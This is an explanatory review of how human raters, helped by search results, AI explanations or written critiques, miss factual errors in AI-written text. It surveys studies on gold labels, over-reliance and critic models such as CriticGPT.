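# Factual errors that survive assisted human verification

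## What assisted raters are asked to check

In assisted human verification, people called raters check AI-written text for factual errors with some form of help. A rater is anyone whom a company or research group pays or asks to judge whether all or part of a text is factually correct. The help may be a set of search results with selected quotations, a written critique of the text, or a list of the separate claims in it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, often make factual errors. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues had three professional raters check eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of the claims that the raters could confirm or refute, about one in five was false. Raters also miss some errors, and a real factual error that is still unmarked when the checking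 ends is called a surviving error.

Developers also use the raters' labels to score AI systems and automatic metrics. A set of human judgments that developers treat as true for this purpose is called a gold standard, and each entry in it is a gold label. To score an automatic fact-checker, developers usually run it over N claims, count the verdicts that match the gold labels, and divide by N. If the raters marked a false claim as correct, a checker that catches the error loses a point, which can change the ranking of checkers.

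Researchers use human labels to test automatic ones. In an early example, *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020), raters marked 418 errors in 21 computer-written basketball reports, and the researchers then tested an automatic metric against those marks. The metric found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it was designed to detect only those two kinds of error. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent conference papers by hand and found that half use LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output). Human labels are increasingly used to test those judges. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, most labels are automatic, and 300 hand-labelled claims are used to test them. The automatic and human labels agree on 90.3% of those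 claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators audited labels from an automatic checker called VeriScore. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

Researchers are interested in giving raters help because checking claims by hand is slow and expensive, and even experts make mistakes. Manual checking cost Niwa and colleagues about 7.50 US dollars per claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) needed over 400 expert-hours for a benchmark of 944 claims from AI-written research reports. By contrast, language models did all the labelling for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of false claims, for roughly 50 dollars. The PhD-level specialists in Huang and colleagues' study judged 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly when they worked alone, and 90.9% after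 they had audited the verdicts of software agents.

### An invented answer

Suppose a patient asks an LLM whether a new drug against relapse is worth taking. The patient, the drug, the trial and the reply are all invented:

> In a trial, 12% of patients on the drug relapsed, against 18% on placebo. The drug cuts relapse by a third. Hospital admissions therefore fell by a third. The company's internal follow-up shows five years of benefit.

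The trial figures are true. "Cuts relapse by a third" is also true, since 12 is two-thirds of 18, but the difference is only six percentage points, and a patient who thinks the drug spares 33 people in every hundred is mistaken. The sentence about hospital admissions does not follow, because the trial counted relapses, and admissions can change quite differently. Nobody outside the company can read the internal follow-up. The answer also omits that 5% of patients on the drug suffered liver damage.

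### From text to gold label

Whoever designs the task first chooses the unit, the piece of text that gets one label. Thomson and Reiter gave their raters whole reports, averaging 289 words, and let them mark any wrong word or phrase. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters to judge answers from Google's Gemini one sentence at a time, because good gold labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole responses. Huang and colleagues also use sentences, and count a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it is. They avoid smaller units because the software that splits sentences makes errors.

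In claim decomposition, software (or sometimes the rater) breaks a text into short statements, which raters or an automatic checker then check one at a time. A statement that carries one piece of information is called an atomic fact. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give two reasons for splitting: a search can target one particular point, and a failed check shows which part of the text is wrong. There is no agreed size for the pieces. They cite averages from 20.2 to 32.9 statements per biography, depending on the method. Niwa and colleagues have an LLM split each sentence, replace pronouns with names, restore relations of time, cause and comparison, add missing context, and check that each result is verifiable. This turned 170 answers into 1,913 claims.

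A statement can change meaning when it is taken out of its paragraph. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the claim is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal", a page about someone else of that name can appear to support it. Adding context back can also change the verdict. In a test with artificial evidence and an automatic checker, they found that between 4% and 13% of claims, depending on the rewriting prompt, lost their "supported" verdict because of an added detail rather than the core fact. (They then checked these cases by hand and judged that many of the rewrites had added nothing excessive, so the true rates are lower.) *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a worse outcome, in which the splitting model alters the claim itself and the checker approves a true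 statement that the answer never made. One remedy is to give raters both versions. In the pilot for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), raters could switch between the bare statement and the one with context, but in the main round they saw only the one with context.

Studies also differ in the evidence raters use. Thomson and Reiter let raters use any website they knew, and asked whether a statement was true in the world, regardless of the writing system's input data. Niwa and colleagues fixed the evidence in advance. An LLM wrote a search query for each claim, and raters saw up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, mainly government, universities, companies and news media. The list excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict. Fixing the evidence gives every rater the same material and makes the labels traceable, but raters can't take account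 of facts that appear only on unlisted sites or in PDFs, which the procedure drops.

The rater then judges the unit against the evidence. Jain and colleagues' raters count a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is, and a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. Read literally, the claim about the company's internal follow-up would count as accurate, because raters can't find evidence against a document they can't see. But a rater could also choose "Unsupported", which the analysis counts as inaccurate, so the two instructions conflict. Niwa and colleagues instead require a passage that supports the claim, and have raters label it "NotEnoughInfo" if there is none. They also give raters a reference date, because the right answer to 46% of their questions can change over time. Few instructions tell raters to examine the links between facts. *FECT* (2025), on AI-written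 claims about call-centre conversations, is an exception. Its raters break down each claim themselves and look for explicit or implied evidence that the relation it states holds.

Recording the verdict means choosing from a fixed list of labels, and the lists differ more than one might expect:

- Jain and colleagues' study raters had "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" and "Disputed", plus options for sentences that needed no check or that they could not assess. For the analysis everything shrinks to accurate or inaccurate, the only two values in the gold labels.
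- Thomson and Reiter's raters sorted errors into wrong numbers, wrong names, other wrong words, "context error" (a phrase that causes a false inference because of what surrounds it), "not checkable" and "other".
- *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has "Incorrect Fact", "Not Checkable", "Misleading" and "Other".
- *MUCH* began with a neutral label and dropped it, because it caused most of the disagreement between annotators.

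Dropping a troublesome label raises agreement among raters, but they must then mark the claims that needed it as true or false. None of these lists has an entry for something the text should have mentioned but did not.

The last step is to combine several raters' labels into one. In the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed, three is the most common number of raters, and majority vote is the most common way to settle disagreements among the papers that report a method. In Thomson and Reiter's data, a majority of the three raters identified 19 context errors. For 9 of these, the remaining rater had marked nothing, and when the researchers looked at such disagreements, they concluded that this rater had usually missed the error. If one rater in three misses errors that often, two will sometimes miss the same error, and a majority vote will then discard the only correct mark.

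Niwa and colleagues instead let one rater's "Supported" or "Refuted" override "NotEnoughInfo" from the other two, because it comes with a passage as evidence. They use voting only when raters contradict each other outright. This rule preserves the label of a rater who searched hardest, but also that of a rater who accepted a weak page as proof. As a check, two more raters relabelled 50 claims, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them. These raters received the passage with each claim, so the check tested how raters read the evidence but not how they searched for it.

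Outsiders often cannot tell what raters were asked to check. Only about half of the papers in Mei and colleagues' survey include the raters' guidelines.

### What each kind of help adds

Jain and colleagues built an assistant from Gemini 1.5 Pro that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects verbatim quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. They showed different groups of raters different parts of this output. Raters who see only the searches and quotations get help finding evidence but must still judge the claims themselves. Raters who also see the explanation and verdict get help with judging too, but they risk over-reliance, which means following the assistant's judgment when it is wrong and so doing worse than they would without help.

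A critique is a written comment, usually by a model such as CriticGPT, that points out a possible flaw in a text. Critiques mainly affect the judging step, by showing the rater where to look and why. They are also the least constrained of the three forms, because a critic can raise any objection. For the invented answer, it might object that the reply does not mention side effects. Huang and colleagues' procedure is similar, but the comment targets the label instead of the text. A software agent that disagrees with the current label submits its own verdict with reasons, and an expert decides whether those reasons are stronger than the ones already recorded.

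Claim decomposition splits an answer into a list of claims for raters to check one at a time. A rater with a list is less likely to skim past the second half of a long sentence, and can say exactly what is wrong. But the list comes from the answer, so it can't include anything the answer left out. A crude splitter will also turn "Hospital admissions therefore fell by a third" into "Hospital admissions fell by a third", so raters don't check whether the "therefore" is justified.

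None of the three adds a label to the rater's list or changes how the votes combine.

### Four conditions for catching an error

To catch an error, a rater has to see the unit of text that contains it, reach the evidence, draw the needed inference, and have a label for the result. Surviving errors can be sorted by which of these four conditions fails, though none of the studies named here tested the conditions as a set.

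| Condition that fails | Error that survives | In the invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rater is shown the unit that contains the error | Omission | Liver damage in 5% of patients |
| The rater can reach the evidence | Uncheckable claim | Five years of benefit in the internal follow-up |
| The rater draws the needed inference | Inference error | "Hospital admissions therefore fell by a third" |
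| The rater has a label for the error | Misleading true statement | "Cuts relapse by a third" |

An omission is missing information that an adequate answer to the question needed. Leaving out the liver damage is an omission if a patient asks whether the drug is worth taking, but not if a student asks only for the two relapse rates. Because no sentence in the answer mentions the liver damage, raters get no unit about it to check, and they can label every sentence correctly without catching the omission. Finding omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain, so it is a different task from the one described so far. Thomson and Reiter make the same distinction when they contrast their method with Pyramid, an older technique for summaries that checks whether expected content is present but does not look for mistakes in the rest.

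When a claim is uncheckable, the rater is looking at the right sentence but cannot reach any source that would confirm or refute it. The claim may be true, but if it is false, the error survives even when the rater is more careful.

An inference error is a false conclusion, order, cause or combination built from facts that are each correct. The rater can open the trial report and confirm the figures of 12% and 18%, but the inference introduced by "therefore" is false. To catch it, the rater has to ask whether fewer relapses must mean proportionally fewer admissions, and a rater who is matching sentences to quotations has no particular reason to do that.

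A misleading true statement is literally correct but leads a reasonable reader to a false belief. The rater may notice the problem and work out the six percentage points, but if the form offers only "accurate" and "inaccurate", the honest answer is "accurate". A "Misleading" label would let the rater record the objection.

The four conditions overlap. A rater who never works out the six points has failed on the inference before any label matters, and an omission usually lacks both a label and a unit. Huang and colleagues used a partly similar scheme to write seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the material to measure how many the raters catch. The scheme separates faults in collecting, analysing and generalizing from sources. It describes where the report's writer went wrong, whereas the four conditions describe where the checker does. Because they made each seeded error by altering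 an existing sentence, their test cannot show how raters deal with a fact that is missing from the whole report.

Adding raters does little to fix any of these failures. Three people who read the same units, with the same pages and the same list of labels, will tend to miss the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Huang and colleagues object more generally that agreement statistics do not detect blind spots that the raters share.

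## Raters with search results and selected evidence

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how much search results and selected quotations help raters. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the app Bard. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check.

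### Ten versions of one test

The assistant follows the five steps described earlier: split, search, quote, explain, give a verdict. Each search returns about five results, each with a snippet of a couple of sentences, and the assistant quotes from these snippets. The researchers trained the assistant to keep searching until it can judge every claim.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of the assistant's confidence, which tracked its real accuracy fairly well.

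The assistant matched the gold label on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual raters without help, hired through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, matched it 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and a majority vote of unaided raters scored 71.3%. Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences to compare forms of help, because a human check can still improve on the assistant's labels there.

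The study had ten groups of about 72 raters each, and no rater was in more than one group. One group worked without help. One saw the assistant's search results, and another saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of the explanation, the verdict and the confidence score. The tenth saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The table gives the share of individual judgments that matched the gold label.

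| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except the confidence score | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. For raters without help, one figure caption in the paper has 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown in the last two columns.)

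Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that beat no help by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline, and the simplest correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The last two columns contain a more interesting result.

### When the assistant is wrong

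Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by comparing raters with and without help on the sentences where the assistant's verdict is wrong. Under-reliance occurs when a rater gives the wrong label even though the assistant's verdict is right.

Raters who saw the explanations and verdicts had the least under-reliance and the most over-reliance. They did very well when the assistant was right and worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also did significant harm on the sentences the assistant got wrong, even without any explanation. The quotations helped when the assistant was right, and when it was wrong they made no significant difference. (For these raters the assistant's verdict was hidden, so a "wrong" assistant may still have found the right page and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.)

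An older experiment with a different model, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), had similar results. Participants judged claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Half of the claims were true. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search program, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. Both groups were right about 73% of the time, compared with 59% for people with no help. Participants took one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT's answer was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the paragraphs and 49% for those with no help.

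Si and colleagues also showed people search results and ChatGPT's explanation together. Accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong was 43%, no better than with no help. When people instead saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, accuracy on these claims was 56%, but accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT got right fell from 87% to 73%. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences mean little.

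In both experiments, plain evidence did no measurable harm where the model failed, but it barely helped. Jain and colleagues' raters gained 2.5 points on the sentences the model got wrong, and Si and colleagues' participants gained 5 points over people who were guessing. These small gains matter for surviving errors because a human check is supposed to catch the errors the model misses.

Explanations do not increase over-reliance in every experiment. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI verdict on each claim, a confidence score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some also saw an explanation. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarizes the experiment, adds that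 explanations did not increase over-reliance, and that people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Because the comparison group also saw the verdict and confidence score, the result suggests that adding an explanation does little further harm when raters already see a verdict, but it does not show whether they should see the verdict.

Where evidence appears on the screen probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on a model's source links only 22–28% of the time. In their pilot, which showed the documents on screen and had no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To make participants pay attention to the AI, the researchers then limited them to five minutes per claim and asked whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true. So the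 main experiment measures trust in an assistant more than it measures fact-checking.

Jain and colleagues also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their labels right. Among raters without help, this raised accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a larger gain than the quotations brought. But over-reliance persisted. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw explanations and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those who had no help.

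### Practice, and the combined procedure

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings per sentence, about six, from raters who saw search results and quotations. On the 280 sentences, individual raters scored 75.1% and a majority vote scored 84.5%. When the researchers used this vote for the 280 sentences and the assistant's own verdicts for the other 1,638, where the assistant was more confident, the results matched the gold label on 91.3% of all sentences. The same procedure with unaided raters had reached 89.3%, and the assistant alone 87.7%.

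It isn't clear how much of the last two points came from the evidence. The raters without help came from the first wave of the study, while the later round was open to everyone who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the high score. By a third wave with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard ones. In that wave, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the complete output, with verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%. The combined procedure reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations.

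Professional gold-standard labelers have a lot of practice, so the third wave probably reflects their work better than the earlier waves do. Its results suggest that quotations mostly replace a skill that raters develop with practice anyway.

About three-quarters of the combined procedure's remaining mistakes are in sentences that it never sends to a rater. Based on the accuracy figures, the assistant was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was more confident about, and the raters' majority was wrong on about 43 of the 280 sent to them. The 91.3% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences that they used for scoring.

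### Missed errors and false alarms

A rater can miss a real error or mark a correct sentence as an error, which is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that raters catch. Accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, and Jain and colleagues do not report them separately. They also score "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake, although it is neither a miss nor a false alarm. Raters with quotations might have scored higher because they caught more errors or because they doubted fewer true sentences.

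A more recent experiment shows how much raters can miss when they see only selected evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a language model had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were planted errors, which the researchers had told the model to make plausible. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the fact, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the fact was right.

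Accuracy was similar in all three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. But Irons and colleagues also report how often people accepted a fact as correct. Together with the 30% of errors, this is enough to estimate sensitivity. If C is accuracy, A is the share of facts accepted, S is sensitivity and F is the share of correct facts rejected, then

C = 0.7(1 − F) + 0.3S
A = 0.7(1 − F) + 0.3(1 − S)

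Subtracting the second line from the first gives C − A = 0.3(2S − 1), so S = 0.5 + (C − A)/0.6. The results are approximate because 30% is an average.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Facts accepted | Errors caught (S) | Correct facts rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% |

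The explanation group's accuracy was only five points below that of the group with the whole article, but it missed more than twice as many errors. The accuracy gap was small because the explanation group accepted nearly every fact, and 70% of the facts were correct. Its members also reported more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, though the facts were all they had seen of it. If the seeded errors had been 10% of the facts instead of 30%, and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the best accuracy of the three, at about 92%.

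The test is hard on explanations because the researchers told the model to justify each fact, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes argued against a wrong fact anyway, and the researchers kept those arguments. The test was easier on paragraphs, since many of the seeded errors flatly contradicted the article. For example, one moved a Scottish study to Alberta. On facts that summarized several parts of an article, people with the whole text were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, although that difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues' snippets are even shorter than a paragraph.

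Jain and colleagues' figures cannot include two other kinds of surviving error. They leave out omissions, because the raters judged single sentences, and any errors that the three trained raters also missed, because the gold label then counts the miss as correct. The researchers reviewed some of the gold labels and found them very accurate, but a second check of the same kind can miss the same errors. Strictly speaking, the 73.3% measures agreement with better-trained raters.

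### How a search can confirm an error

Searching online can make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without instructions to search online. Professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. In the first experiment, people without the instructions rated false or misleading articles as true about 30% of the time, and the instructions raised this by 5.7 percentage points. In the other four, the increase was between 6.6 and 10.7 points. One of these four used articles published three to six months earlier, so fact-checks had had time to appear.

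In the second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed to true. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% changed to false.

Searching also made people more likely to believe *true* articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. This can make overall accuracy misleading. If four out of five statements are true and searching has the same effects as in that experiment, accuracy rises by about 4.6 points (0.8 × 7.2 − 0.2 × 5.7), but the share of false statements that people accept also rises by 5.7 points, from 30% to nearly 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that searching helps raters, even though it lets more errors through.

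This can happen when the query repeats the wording of the claim. In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google searches with a browser plug-in. About 9% of the queries were the headline or web address of the article. Of these, 77% brought up at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap is due to the article itself turning up, but without it the figures are still 57% and 18%. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", a phrase used only by people spreading the story. Searches that included the word "engineered" led to unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did.

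Software also writes queries this way. In a sample output from Jain and colleagues, the sentence being checked is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, and the assistant's first query is "strawberries good source of vitamin C". One quotation it selects gives the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, and another gives 58.8 mg. The explanation uses the 58.8 mg figure to conclude that 100 g more than covers an adult's daily 40 mg, and the assistant reports 95% confidence. The sentence may well be true, but at the low end of the range, 100 g would cover only an eighth of the daily amount. A rater would have to read the quotations to notice this.

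A page can match the topic of a claim without supporting its detail. In the invented drug answer from the previous section, one claim was that hospital admissions fell by a third. A search for it would bring up the trial report, which covers the right drug and patients but reports a fall of a third in relapses, not admissions. A rater in a hurry could easily take that as confirmation. Si and colleagues gave participants the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. One participant read the Wikipedia paragraphs and found a couple of tours but nothing about eleven, yet still judged the claim to be true, even though the same screen showed ChatGPT's correct explanation that the evidence did not support it. Jain and colleagues' quotations are guaranteed to be word for word, but they may still not settle the claim, and Jain and colleagues warned raters of this in the interface.

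Sometimes the reliable page isn't among the results. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge the claim only 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, ChatGPT's answers were less accurate (67.6% against 80.4%), and so were people's judgments in every group that had help. On the open web, there may be no reliable page to find. Researchers call a topic or phrase a data void when a search engine has little credible material to return for it, so unreliable sites fill the top of the list. Data voids are especially likely for false stories, because serious news outlets often don't cover them and fact-checkers never check most of them.

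Better search results seem to remove the harm from searching, but they may not make people better at spotting false articles. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who had not searched. People who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe them as people who had not searched. The comparison wasn't randomized, since people's results depended on their own queries, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in a headline.

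In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people found the content of a misleading video less credible on average after searching the internet, with the mean rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They had found the videos fairly unconvincing from the start, which may explain the difference. People who already doubt a claim might search for reasons to reject it, though Aslett and colleagues' second experiment shows that doubters can also come to believe a false one.

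It's unclear how far the news experiments apply to raters of AI text. Aslett and colleagues' participants were members of the public with little guidance on how to search, and the searches date from 2019 to 2021. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false (Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was in the same direction but no longer significant in two of four experiments. Trained raters probably write better queries, and a list of approved domains like the one Niwa and colleagues use would exclude the unreliable sites. But a rater who finds nothing still has to choose a label, and if the instructions count a claim as accurate whenever no reputable source contradicts it, the rater will mark a false claim as accurate.

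## Raters with written critiques

A written critique can make a rater doubt a sentence, whereas search results are most useful once the rater already doubts it. The rater reviews the model's list of possible flaws, accepts the comments that are correct, rejects the rest, and adds any flaws the model missed. Accepting a comment may take one click, but finding a flaw the model missed requires reading the text about as closely as a rater without help would.

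Two early experiments at OpenAI tested this with paid raters. The models they used are now several generations old.

### Summaries with a hidden flaw

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave raters a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. Each question had three summaries: one from a model, one from a person working honestly, and one from the same person with a deliberate, subtle flaw. For each summary, one rater listed flaws without help, and another saw up to eight comments from the model, with those it scored most helpful first. Raters had no time limit.

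Raters with written critiques reported about 50% more flaws. That increase alone proves little, because a rater who sees eight objections may accept some bad ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries therefore recorded the flaw they planted and later checked whether raters had found it. Raters found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them (each figure is uncertain by about five points). Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, although the summaries were short and the raters had the source in front of them.

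### Code, and answers rated "flawless"

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Its main task was reviewing Python code, so the results are weaker evidence about factual prose. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. Other contractors, with a median of five years of Python experience, then reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Judges who did not know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The reviewers did worse mostly because they wrote shorter reviews, and they sometimes did not know the software library used.

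In another condition, the contractor's form already contained CriticGPT's comments, and the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to them. These teams wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's alone. They reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT alone, though more than contractors alone. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, and filtering can't catch bugs that CriticGPT missed.

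McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". When the critique identified a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped the raters, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. The problems were also not necessarily factual errors.

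### From flaws to verdicts

A gold label records a rater's judgment, and finding more flaws does not guarantee a more accurate judgment. Saunders and colleagues first tried critiques on a different task, in which raters chose the better of two answers, and used the combined choices of five unaided raters as the reference. Human-written critiques made individual raters significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques led to small gains that could have been due to chance.

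McAleese and colleagues used a more reliable reference, pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems in which test runs had shown which solution worked. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Giving them one critique of each solution did not help significantly, because the critics could not find the bugs in solutions to problems this hard.

Results were much better in a more recent study of factual text by Huang and colleagues, where specialists became far more accurate once they audited software agents' objections to existing labels. But the agents attached evidence that an expert could check, and the auditing ran over several rounds, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the objections themselves. *ExCritique* (2026) also reports that people found more of the problematic AI-written explanations with help, but from a visual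 interface rather than a written critique.

### Errors missing from the list

If the critic doesn't mention an error, a rater may assume there isn't one. The experiment on summaries shows signs of this. Assisted raters accepted about as many model comments as unaided raters found flaws. Their total was about 50% higher, so they must have written only about half as many comments of their own as unaided raters did. That would be harmless if the model had only listed flaws they would have written down anyway, but they probably also spent less time reading for themselves. In an earlier round, raters who saw eight comments spent 6.3 minutes on each summary, the same as raters who saw none. Neither OpenAI paper reports how often raters caught a flaw that was *not* on the critic's list, which would settle the question.

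The errors a critic leaves out depend partly on its training. CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs inserted into code, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A rater who doesn't know this could take the lack of comments on such errors to mean the code has none.

Newer critics still miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools, with no human raters. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. A rater who relied on the best one would get no hint of 29 errors. Pooling critics would reduce that number but would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports relatively poor results for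 automatic reviewers on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. These should have been fairly easy to find, since human raters judged that about a third of a sample did not fit the surrounding sentences.

### Flaws a model can detect but not state

A model can sometimes tell that a text is flawed without being able to say what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries for the same question and then choosing between them in two ways:

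- **By score.** The model estimates the probability that each summary contains a flaw, and the summary with the lower estimate wins.
- **By critique.** The model writes a critique of each summary, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the summary with the milder flaw wins.

The written critiques seem to leave out some of what the score reflects, because choosing summaries by the score gave better ones than having a person choose with the critiques. The gap did not shrink as the models got larger. Showing the person eight critiques per summary narrowed it but did not close it.

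The score may partly reflect clues that don't help a rater, such as the writing style of an author who often makes mistakes. The gap also depends on the task. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, choosing by critique worked better than choosing by score, partly because a program threw out invalid critiques. A critique can still help when a detector's score is low. McAleese and colleagues looked at the programs where a separately trained bug detector was most confidently wrong, and critics still named the inserted bug in about 54% of them.

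In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five collections of long answers in which experts had marked the errors. They asked newer models whether each answer was flawed and, if so, where. One collection has 191 very hard science questions, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one that experts had checked and often rewritten. Another language model judged whether the error the critic named was the first one in the solution. These results are for automatic critics working without human raters.

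| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Error correctly named | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Much of the difference between the first two columns reflects indiscriminate flagging rather than errors that the model detected but could not express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged nearly every flawed solution, but it also flagged most of the correct ones (last column). The matching was also strict. Even a model that had the correct solution to compare against named the same first error as the expert only 74% of the time.

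A critique that correctly flags a flawed solution but gives the wrong reason may do more harm than it appears to. Suppose a critic blames step 3 when the mistake is in step 5. A careful rater checks step 3, finds nothing wrong, and rejects the comment, so the rater's diligence lets the error in step 5 survive.

There is also evidence that critics can outdo experts at finding errors. For their medical collection, Recchia and colleagues selected exam questions so that most of GPT-4's answers would be wrong. A clinician who could search the web recognized only 44% of the wrong answers. o3-mini recognized 78% of them, and in 66% it named the error that the clinician reviewers had described. It flagged none of the 62 correct answers. A doctor who saw o3-mini's critiques would probably have caught more errors, but no doctors saw them in the study.

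### Real flaws among invented ones

A rater can also overlook a correct critique because the comments around it are wrong or trivial. Saunders and colleagues publish randomly chosen samples of their model's comments. All five comments on one summary, which described former US secretary of state Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, were about the spelling of "principals", and two proposed a wrong correction.

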